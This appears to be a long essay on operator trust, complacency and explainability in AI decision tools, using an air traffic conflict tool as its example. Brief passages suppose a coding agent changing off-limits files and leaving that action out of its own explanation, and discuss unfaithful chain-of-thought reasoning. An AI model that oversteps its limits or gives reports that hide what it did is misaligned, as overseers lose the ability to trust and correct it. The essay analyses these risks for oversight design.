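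### Attention falls as reliability rises

An operator becomes complacent when she checks a system less closely because she expects it to be right. Dell'Acqua's model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is much like the rule behind the maze experiments. In the model, a worker makes the effort to find the right answer herself only if the machine is wrong often enough to justify it.

Suppose checking an advisory is worth the controller's effort only if the advisory has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. With a tool that is wrong 25 percent of the time, she checks everything, and all her decisions are right. With a better tool that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, she stops checking, and 5 percent of her decisions are wrong. The better tool has led to worse decisions, and improving it further would make all her decisions right again only if the tool became perfect.

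The worker in this model isn't being careless, since the effort she saves matters more to her than the harm she suffers from errors. But the errors may also harm other people. Buijsman describes a financial game in which Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed AI advice against their own assessment, often with bad results for third parties.

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent or almost always, and they knew which accuracy to expect. The recruiters practiced on twelve applications with feedback, then judged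 the other 32 without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

| Estimates for the last 32 applications | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The 75 and 85 percent groups made about the same share of correct decisions, and neither did worse than the recruiters without AI. The less accurate AI came out ahead only on the score that included recruiters' confidence, and that difference was borderline statistically significant. The experiment has become better known for a stronger result that it did not find. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse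 decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other recruiters. Those with the 85 percent AI took about as long as those with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the worse AI made people careful than that the better one made them inattentive.

The averages also give a rough estimate of each group's errors. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI must have followed about half of its wrong recommendations, which is overreliance on about 7 percent of all applications. Those with the 75 percent AI followed hardly any wrong ones. This difference fits the idea of complacency. But recruiters also rejected correct recommendations, on about 18 percent of applications with the 85 percent AI and about 23 percent with the 75 percent AI. If the recruiters with the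 85 percent AI had followed it blindly, they would have been right 85 percent of the time instead of 74. The model does not predict this because it is built on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Dell'Acqua reports that more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the 75 percent AI but gained less than their colleagues from the near-perfect one, because they were more inclined to think for themselves. The same habit would protect a controller from a mediocre tool's mistakes, but it would also lead her to disregard good advice from an excellent tool.

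This evidence doesn't show attention fading as trust grows. The recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the 32 applications as in the first, and the whole job took about an hour. They responded to an accuracy figure and eight practice cases with the AI. A controller's attention might decline over a year of good advice, but testing that would take a year-long study.

If it did decline, explanations would help only if they took almost no effort to use. The heatmaps in the circuit-board factory let inspectors see a missing component at a glance, and a controller who had stopped checking might still notice something that obvious. A paragraph of reasons would add to the work she had decided to skip. If the tool fails once in a thousand advisories, outcome feedback would discourage checking, because every uneventful week would seem to confirm that she doesn't need to.

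### When the record no longer applies

A track record covers only the conditions a system has met so far. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and made cars slow down in the middle of the highway. A driver who had used the software only by day could have had months of good experience with it and no warning of this mistake. A display that marked the moon as a traffic light would have shown her what was wrong, but only after the car began to slow down. Buijsman notes that it generally takes extensive testing to find such mistakes.

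Trust can also go wrong when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how a more accurate version of an AI system can make a team perform worse. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this and continues to trust its predictions for them.

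Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's successes that the new version preserves:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update has introduced no new errors. To see what the score can miss, suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes errors only on younger patients, so she checks those patients herself, and her checks are always right.

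| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on younger patients, which she catches | 50 | 0 |
| Errors on elderly patients, which she misses | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy of her decisions | 100% | 98% |

The new version has made her decisions worse, and she still spends time checking younger patients, for whom it is now always right. Yet its compatibility score is 930/950, or almost 0.98. No version with 98 percent accuracy could score lower here, because even if all 20 of its errors are new, it preserves 930 of the 950 successes. For very accurate systems, the score is therefore always close to 1 and is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Where the new errors fall matters more. Bansal and colleagues have a stricter standard, local compatibility, which an update meets if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old one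 and the old one was right.

They tested the effect of updates with an online game. Players decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting right advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost sixteen. Players could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would have earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

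Accepting one wrong answer from Marvin wiped out the earnings from accepting four correct ones. After 75 of the 150 boxes, some players received a version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time, up from 80 percent. In one group, the new version's errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only the small blue squares, and players did better than before. In another group, the new version made mistakes on boxes Marvin had previously got right, and players did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent.

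The players saw the result of every decision, and their performance settled down again as they learned the new pattern. Learning would take longer for the doctor, who has to wait up to a month to find out whether a patient comes back. Learning also depends on how regular the errors are. Bansal and colleagues say the full version of their work, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), shows that people learn where an AI fails more easily when few features identify its errors and it always fails in the same cases.

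Ordinary training does nothing to prevent incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The second models were all better at ranking cases by risk, but they got right only 40 to 76 percent of the cases the first models had got right. That increase in training data is extreme, and a routine update might introduce far fewer new errors.

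Developers can reduce the damage by changing what they train the new version to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases that the old version got right)

The second term penalises new errors, and a larger λ makes the penalty heavier. In the three prediction tasks, developers could make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. A developer who set λ too high would preserve the doctor's old habits but make the predictions for her patients less accurate.

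Explaining each prediction would not reliably prevent this failure, because the doctor no longer checks the system's advice on the patients for whom it is now wrong. She would learn more from a one-sentence warning that the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients. But to write that warning, someone must first test both versions and compare their results case by case.

That comparison is harder for a language model that people use for many kinds of work, because there may be no agreed right answers to compare. The operator may not know there is a new version. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the same problem arises when a provider updates an AI service that other companies have built applications on.

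### When the record covers the wrong thing

An operator's experience with an AI can be recent and extensive but irrelevant to what she needs to know. Suppose a coding agent has completed 500 tasks for a developer, but changing off-limits files would have made the work easier in only five of them. If the agent left those files alone all five times, the developer has a lot of evidence of its competence but very little of its restraint. From those five cases, she cannot rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent would overstep its limits in as many as 45 percent of such situations.

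This is the practical difference between performance trust and moral trust. The developer would learn more about the agent's restraint from tests than from ordinary work, because tests can create many opportunities to overstep and ordinary work may offer few. An explanation from the agent would be a weaker safeguard, since it could omit the action the developer would object to. A complete log of the agent's actions would include that action even if the agent never mentioned it.

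In other cases, an explanation is the better safeguard. Buijsman discusses a system that scores people's criminality from pictures of their faces. It might do well on a technical test of accuracy, perhaps because the pictures of convicted people came from a different source and so looked different. More tests on similar pictures would only add to the misleading record. But an expert who learned that the score came from facial structure would reject it at once, because facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Durán and Jongsma would reject it too, because their standard of reliability includes expert knowledge of whether a system's output is a sensible basis for the decision. It's hard to see how anyone could apply that standard without some account of what the system bases its output on.

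### Explanations that earn undeserved trust

An explanation can itself lead people to trust an AI when they shouldn't. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other thirty were wrong and had explanations that argued for them. The participants, recruited at an American university and online, rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

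| Average trust rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation was the main reason | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge was the main reason | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |

Participants gave the explanation as their main reason about 65 percent of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they did, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the explanation can't tell when the answer is wrong.

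That conclusion needs some care, because participants trusted right answers more over all the questions, by nearly 0.4 points. Someone who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge would probably have given that knowledge as the reason for their rating. The first row of the table would then mostly contain cases where nobody had noticed the error, so its ratings would be close together largely because of how the table groups them.

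The differences between types of question don't have this problem. Participants were much more suspicious of wrong answers to easy questions. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by about 0.2 points. They also preferred the wrong answers in medicine and business. The pattern fits the verification-cost account, because people depend most on an explanation when they can't check the answer. Operators also have the most reason to want an explanation in those cases, which makes explanations a weaker safeguard.

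Fan and colleagues also found that participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while the gap was 1.07 points among those over 65, a small group. People who already trusted AI strongly lowered their ratings most when an answer was wrong, but still gave wrong answers an average of 4.61. The most effective misleading explanations resembled ordinary expert advice, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. An operator who watches only for obvious manipulation may therefore miss the most effective kind.

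The experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added, because nobody saw the answers without them. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations. The ratings measure trust, not reliance, since participants did not have to act on the answers. Licensed professionals might be harder to mislead on their own subject, but Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which explanations of older kinds of models also misled experts.

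People grew only slightly warier after seeing thirty wrong answers, with their average rating falling from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 towards the end. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made no detectable difference to the next rating. Most participants' general trust in AI was the same after the session as before it. About 10 percent went from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, and about 11 percent went from neutral to somewhat trusting it.

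In Fan and colleagues' study, the average rating of the next answer was 4.1 after one detected error and close to 2 after ten in a row, but this difference doesn't show that repeated detection lowered anyone's trust by that much. The study counted an error as detected whenever a participant rated a wrong answer 3 or less. Anyone who gives ten such ratings in a row is probably a sceptical person, or has stopped reading, and would be likely to give the eleventh answer a low rating too.

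Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and the procedure Fan and colleagues describe did not include telling participants this. Most people would surely have noticed the errors within a dozen questions if they had been shown the right answers. In the speed-dating experiments, a single screen showing the model's accuracy changed how far people followed it. Outcome feedback would probably have protected Fan and colleagues' participants far better than another explanation, provided somebody knew the right answers in time.

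Truong and colleagues warn that superficial explanations could reduce the demand for genuine ones. The experiment doesn't test this, because participants saw an explanation with every answer whether they wanted one or not.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A sound explanation of a right answer may have nothing to do with how the system arrived at it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. In Fan's experiment, the researchers chose each answer in advance and had a language model write an explanation for it. None of these explanations, including the valid ones for right answers, recorded how a system had worked out the answer, and participants had no way to tell this from the text.

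Language models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Fan and colleagues cite several studies that document unfaithful, incorrect or invented explanations. Arcuschin and co-authors state their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. A chain of thought is the series of steps that a model writes out on the way to its answer, and it looks like a record of the model's reasoning even when it isn't an accurate one. Many chains of thought may be faithful, but an operator can't tell from reading a single one whether it is.

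How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the controller wants it for. It can still support a good decision if she can check the argument herself. Suppose the conflict tool's advice is to deal with the higher aircraft first because it is faster. She can see on the radar whether it is faster, and if that is a good reason for the order, she can accept the advice even if the tool based it on something else.

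An explanation that doesn't match how the tool decides is of little use for predicting what the tool will do next. If the tool says it put an aircraft first because it was faster, but in fact always puts the higher aircraft first, the controller will wrongly expect it to reverse the order when the lower one is faster. She will also be more confident of this than if the tool had given no reason.

Engineers can test for this by changing the stated reason and leaving everything else alone. They might take 100 recorded conflicts in which the higher aircraft was faster, swap the two speeds and run the tool again. If speed decides the order, the tool should now put the lower aircraft first. If it still puts the higher one first in 90 of them, speed was not the main reason, contrary to the explanation. The controller can't run this test during a shift, and the outcomes she sees may never reveal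 the fault, because putting the higher aircraft first may work well enough for months, until a conflict in which the lower one is more urgent.

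## Reasons to explain that earned trust does not remove

Suppose the controller has used the conflict tool for a year, its record covers the traffic she handles, and nobody has changed the software. She rightly trusts it, and one busy afternoon she follows its advice to turn one aircraft and change the altitude of another without asking why. Her supervisor, an investigator or an airline may still want to know why. Philosophers disagree about whether such people have a right to an explanation when the system is reliable enough.

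### The case that reliability is enough

Much of this debate is about medicine. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that hospitals should not give up accuracy to get explanations. In Buijsman's account, London starts from a duty to prevent harm to patients. A less accurate system harms them by missing more diseases or sending more people for unnecessary tests. Doctors also can't hold AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet, since they have often used treatments without a theory of why they work. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and an opaque system finds 950 of them while an explainable one finds 900. A hospital that chooses the explainable system leaves 50 more people undiagnosed.

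London's argument assumes that explainable systems are less accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for this trade-off and found no clear one, so a hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. London also limits his conclusion to areas where people don't understand the underlying causes. Air traffic control is different, because engineers know why two aircraft converge and can calculate how far apart a turn will keep them.

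Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that making an algorithm transparent could justify trust in it. If a second program shows how a skin-cancer detector relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to its diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe that program, which may be as opaque as the detector. This objection has less force against explanations that operators can check themselves, such as the heatmaps in the circuit-board factory.

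They argue that a doctor can trust a reliable system even if nobody can explain it, a view they call "computational reliabilism". They count a system as reliable if its results are trustworthy most of the time. Evidence that a system is reliable comes from four sources, which Durán and Formanek first proposed for computer simulations.

| Evidence of reliability | What it could mean for the conflict tool |
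|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Engineers compare its solutions with known answers and its predictions with recorded flights |
| Robustness analysis | Engineers check that its advice does not depend on a quirk of the model |
| History of implementations | The methods behind it have worked, or failed, in earlier systems |
| Expert knowledge | Experienced controllers judge its advice |

Durán and Jongsma would add transparency to this list. They call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

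They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the algorithm's result, but each still has to defend a decision that the result alone doesn't justify. The controller's advisory also involves a choice about which aircraft takes the detour, and knowing that the advisory will keep the two apart doesn't show that this choice is fair.

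Krishnan, whose 2020 paper Buijsman discusses, considers three reasons for demanding explainability and rejects each. The first is that people need a justification for using an output. Like Durán and Jongsma, she replies that reliability provides one. The second is that explanations expose discrimination. Krishnan answers that statistics on a system's outcomes can do this too. If the conflict tool put the higher aircraft first in 900 of 1,000 equally urgent pairs, a supervisor would know something was wrong without any explanation. The third is that people need to reconcile the system's output with their own judgement. She thinks knowing which features the system considered is enough for this. This is the weakest of her replies, because lists of important features have helped people little in experiments.

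### When an accurate explanation misleads

Researchers in Utrecht also object that explanations can do harm. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that doctors find it hard not to read an explanation of a model as an account of what causes the disease. They may then trust a model because it seems to confirm what they believe, or reject a good one because it doesn't. The paper would base trust on careful validation and on studies of how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

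Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built an example of this problem. They invented a set of causes for kidney disease, simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose them. The model worked reasonably well. Given one new patient with the disease and one without, it gave the higher risk to the one with the disease about 80 percent of the time. They then used SHAP, a common explanation method, to show how each factor affected the model's predictions.

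| Factor | Real effect in the simulation | Effect on the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises blood pressure, which causes kidney disease | The smallest of the four factors, which included blood pressure |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk |
| Insulin prescription | None | The largest, and raises the predicted risk |

All three results have an explanation. Smoking adds little information once the model includes blood pressure. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, so a younger patient there is more likely to have kidney disease. Insulin use is a sign of diabetes, which causes kidney disease but was missing from the model's data. A doctor who mistook the predictors for causes might take patients off insulin and make them sicker. A doctor who knew that age raises the risk might reject the model even though it worked.

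The researchers designed the simulation to contain these traps, so it shows that they can occur but not how often they do. The simulation also gives a reason to want explanations. As Carriero and colleagues acknowledge, the link between youth and kidney disease probably doesn't hold outside hospitals. A developer who saw that link could warn a family doctor not to use the model. This fits Grote's view in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere, or gets in the way of good decisions by clinicians and machines together.

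The controller is less likely to make the mistake that worries the Utrecht researchers, because she wants to know whether the tool has taken the closed airspace into account, not what causes aircraft to converge. She could learn this from an accurate description of the tool.

### Buijsman's reply

Buijsman first supposes, as defenders of reliability do, that only outcomes matter. He connects their view to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a form of trial is just if it convicts the guilty and releases the innocent often enough. An AI system would likewise be acceptable if it led to the right decisions often enough. But when a person makes the final decision, the system's accuracy doesn't show how often that decision is right.

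In Schemmer's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 86 percent of the time. People working alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, and people with the AI's help only 53.9 percent. When people with the AI's help disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. User studies found that other people rely on AI too much rather than too little. In both cases, the decisions are worse than would be expected from the AI's accuracy.

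This supports explanation only if explanations improve reliance, and most experiments have found little or no improvement. Buijsman points out that in several of them, participants were also no better at predicting what the AI would do, so the explanations had probably not helped them understand it. He may be right, but his reply makes the claim hard to test, because any explanation that fails to help can be counted as one that people didn't understand.

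A 2024 experiment by Spatola gives him more direct support. Participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot, and those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations. The answer-only group relied on it just as much after it became less accurate. Their trust had been reasonable at first, and explanations might have helped them notice that it no longer was.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, the outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate explainable one. This applies to the controller who relies on a good tool in the right cases. Buijsman's point about reliance therefore doesn't show that she needs explanations, although it is a reason to doubt that many operators are like her.

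His second point, about correcting mistakes, also applies to her. If the tool gives bad advice once in 1,000 cases and her centre receives 200 advisories a day, it will give bad advice about once every five days. Her trust may be fully justified, but somebody still has to find out why those cases went wrong and whether they will recur.

People who object to a decision also need to know the reasons for it. An airline might agree on the positions and speeds of both aircraft but still dispute the reasoning that delayed its flight. More data or a better accuracy figure wouldn't settle that dispute. Henin and Le Métayer have proposed letting people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's. Buijsman likes the idea but doubts that it would work for an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly what rule the system follows or, therefore, how the alternative differs.

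He is less confident that explanations would help developers repair a system. Some mistakes need no explanation, since anyone can see why driving software might mistake a full moon for an orange traffic light. Even when developers know the reason for a subtler mistake, they often can't do much except retrain the system on different data. Researchers have begun to isolate the parts of a neural network that produce particular outputs, but changing those parts can have unintended effects. Engineers can also find some causes by experiment, for example by swapping the speeds of two aircraft and running the conflict tool again. Correcting mistakes without explanations is therefore likely to be slower and less certain, but not impossible.

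### What affected people can claim

All these arguments concern outcomes. Buijsman summarises the work of other philosophers who think that people may have a claim to an explanation even if it would not change any decision.

Vredenburgh bases the claim on a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to know how a system of rules works so that they can plan their lives within it and hold someone to account when it treats them wrongly. Vaassen argues from autonomy that people can't shape their lives to fit their own goals if they don't understand the decisions that affect them. AI systems also give some people power over others, and Lazar thinks that in a democracy those who hold this power have to show that they are using it legitimately. Good results aren't enough, because even power that serves the common good can leave people with no say in how others use it.

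These arguments are weaker for a passenger whose flight lands two minutes late, because the delay barely affects her control over her life. They are stronger for an airline whose aircraft take the longer route week after week. If the airline learned that the tool usually turns the slower aircraft, it could change its schedule or its requested altitudes. If it learned that the tool has a fault, it could ask for a correction. The controller's confidence in the tool, even if well founded, doesn't give the airline the information it needs to do either.

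Some of this information can be given without explaining how the tool works internally. Loi and co-authors, and Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that organisations publish a system's goals, how they translated those goals into technical targets, how well the system performs, what biases it has and how well human oversight works. With this information, the airline could object to a tool that minimised total delay in a way that disadvantaged small airlines, but it couldn't find out why one of its flights had to turn last Tuesday.

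### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Developers can't yet explain most complex AI systems properly, so a strict requirement to explain them would rule them out of high-stakes work. Buijsman proposes requiring only that people be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the AI system that helped them reach it. This means avoiding systems whose output is nearly the decision itself.

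One AI system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. Unlike Sepsis Watch, which gave each patient a risk score, this system lets the doctor base the diagnosis on test results she can interpret and explain. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. At a health insurer, an AI system pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. A customer whose claim is rejected can therefore ask a person for the reasons.

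The screening example only partly meets the requirement. A woman flagged only by the AI can get a full explanation of her eventual diagnosis, but there may be nobody who can tell her why she had to come back for more tests. Buijsman accepts that the decision to call her back also has high stakes, since false alarms can have serious consequences.

The conflict tool is a harder case, because its output is the decision itself. On a quiet night, the controller has time to work out the reasons for the decision herself. She sees that the tracks converge, calculates that the turn will keep the aircraft eight miles apart, and checks that the new altitude is free. She can later explain the decision without mentioning the tool, so it passes Buijsman's test.

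At peak traffic, she can explain only part of it. She knows that the aircraft were in conflict and that the advice looked safe, but not why the tool moved both aircraft when a single turn might have been enough. She can also explain that she relied on the tool because it had handled hundreds of similar conflicts well and she had four other aircraft to deal with. That reason is honest and perhaps good, but it would apply to any other advice the tool might have given.

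Copying the other arrangements would not fully solve this. A tool modelled on the sepsis tool could point out the conflict and show how much room each option leaves, but the controller would still have to choose, and at peak traffic she may not have time. A tool modelled on the insurer's could resolve simple conflicts itself and leave her the hard ones. The insurer can do this partly because customers don't object to being paid, but every instruction to an aircraft affects somebody, and a wrong one could be fatal. Buijsman's proposal therefore works best when a person has time to exercise judgement between the AI's output and the action.

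### Whose question does the controller's trust answer?

The controller's trust affects what she needs to know before she acts. Other people ask different questions about the same turn.

| Who asks | What they want to know | Does her justified trust answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | Should I follow this advice? | Usually, in familiar traffic |
| Her supervisor | Was it reasonable to follow it? | Only if she can show what her trust was based on |
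| An investigator | Why did the tool give this advice, and could it do so again? | No |
| The airline or its passengers | Why did our flight have to turn? | No |

A controller who trusts a tool can't pass that trust on to her supervisor, but she can pass on the evidence for it, such as the tool's certificate and its record in similar traffic. This may satisfy a supervisor who only wants to know whether she acted responsibly. But most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed expected to need more than this when reporting to a supervisor.

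An investigator needs to know what happened inside the tool. If the tool overlooked the closed airspace, the controller's good reasons for trusting it explain why she didn't notice, but not why the tool made the mistake. A record made at the time would be more useful here than an explanation written afterwards.

Holding the controller responsible doesn't fill this gap. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can answer for decisions made with machines they don't fully understand, as they already do with MRI scanners. An investigator would then know whom to ask about a bad decision, but that person may not know why the machine went wrong.

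### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also treats these people separately. Three of its articles deal with explanation or oversight of "high-risk" AI systems.

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the outputs and use them properly, with instructions covering accuracy and limitations |
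| 14 | The person overseeing it | A design that lets her understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it |
| 86 | A person affected by a decision | On request, a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Articles 13 and 14 do not require a reason for every output, so an operator could have good instructions and an override button without learning why the system gave a particular piece of advice. Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the decision and the AI's part in it, but not how the model works, which is close to Buijsman's proposal.

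The EU has postponed most of these duties. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems under the product laws in Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 follow these dates. It is less clear whether Article 86, which covers only Annex III systems, has also been postponed, because it is in a different chapter.

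Neither date determines when the controller's tool must provide explanations. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), the 2028 date covers Section A of Annex I. Civil aviation is in Section B, so the Act does not impose Articles 13 and 14 on it directly. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take such requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI.

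EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA defines explainability in a concept paper, which is non-binding guidance.

A 2026 EASA paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization described the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. A controller who knows the tool well might therefore need only a line on her screen, while the authority would still need enough detail to judge the tool without her experience of it. The paper doesn't list airlines or passengers, and they couldn't rely on Article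 86 either, because Annex III doesn't include air traffic control.

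## Designing a team around trust and explanation

EASA wants the amount of explanation to suit the situation, and the conflict tool's designers have to build that into the interface and the division of work. They decide how the controller and the tool share the tasks of finding conflicts, choosing solutions and instructing pilots. They also decide what the screen always shows, what the controller can ask for, when the tool should give a reason without being asked, and what to store for a supervisor or investigator who asks a month later.

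What an AI tool needs to show its operator depends on how much it does on its own. An air traffic control tool that only suggests turns for aircraft must give the controller information to judge them by. If the tool sends instructions to aircraft itself, it must show her each one early enough for her to stop it, though she may not have time to read a reason.

### What the screen shows by default

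The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014, is one guide to the default display. It matches a level of information to each part of Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive their surroundings, understand them and project what will happen next.

| Level | What the display gives | For the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
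| 1 | The system's current state, goals and plans | Turn one aircraft and climb the other |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Closed airspace rules out a single turn |
| 3 | Predicted results and how uncertain they are | The aircraft will pass seven miles apart, give or take one |

Only level 2 gives reasons. Level 3 gives a prediction, which the controller can later compare with what happened. The levels are independent, so a designer can show the predicted gap between two aircraft without the reasons.

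*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that tested such displays. In one, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They predicted the robot's next state better and trusted it more with all three levels than with fewer, and did not report a heavier workload. The effects were modest, and the display accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in trust. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two experiments with SAT displays, also reports that trust stopped rising after the third level.

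Information about uncertainty was more useful to people who had a choice to make. Mercado and colleagues asked students to review an AI planner's proposals for sending unmanned vehicles to defend a base. The students were best at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels, including uncertainty, and they took no longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment but added uncertainty separately. Students again performed best when they saw everything, but this time they took longer to respond. A controller who has to accept or reject a turn is more like these students than like someone monitoring a robot.

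More detail can also do harm. In the third programme, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles, and an AI assistant sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason with the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. When the age was added, people did about as badly as those given no reason, but they reported more trust than those given the reason alone. The researchers suspect participants found the time ambiguous, because it could just as easily mean how long the fog would last. On the controller's screen, "Weather report 20 minutes old" would be safer than "Storm, 20 min".

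In a second convoy experiment, participants could also see information about both routes. This time, reasons helped little, and people who had described themselves as prone to complacency performed worse when given them. If the radar picture already shows the closed airspace clearly, a sentence about it may only add to the controller's reading.

The wording of an explanation may matter too. Daronnat et al. (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. For the conflict tool, that would favour "these two will pass three miles apart" over "you should turn the first one".

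### Designing for dependence

A good display can't make up for a poor division of work between people and machines. Designers often break the work into tasks and assign each to a person or a machine. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) object that this ignores the joint work that makes a group a team. It also assumes that the same person or machine is always the best choice for a task, when the best choice may change from one hour to the next.

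Johnson and colleagues start from what each partner lacks. They define capacity as everything a partner needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that fetches drinks, for example, may have the refrigerator's location but not enough battery to get there. Interdependence is their term for the relationships that partners form to manage dependencies, which arise when a partner lacks some capacity or could do better with help. A dependency is hard if the work can't go ahead without help, and soft if help could improve the work.

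Each remedy tends to create a new dependency. A blind person who can't navigate alone gets a guide dog, and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a controller who lacks the time to work out a solution at peak traffic gets one from the conflict tool. She then needs to know whether the tool has accounted for the closed airspace, and she needs a way to tell it to leave one aircraft alone because the pilot has reported a sick passenger.

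Johnson and colleagues ask designers to support three properties. Observability means that partners can see what they need to know about each other's state and intentions. Predictability means that each partner acts consistently enough for the other to plan around. Directability means that each can influence what the other does. Explanations can help with the first two, but not the third. If a controller learns that the tool has no information about the sick passenger, the explanation helps her only if she can add that information.

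The same requirements apply in the other direction. If she has already turned an aircraft and the tool still has the old heading, its next advisory may create a conflict. The SAT model's developers reached a similar view and extended the model to two-way communication. In their example, an agent shows that it built a plan around three constraints, and the operator, who has seen an intelligence report, tells it to ignore one of them.

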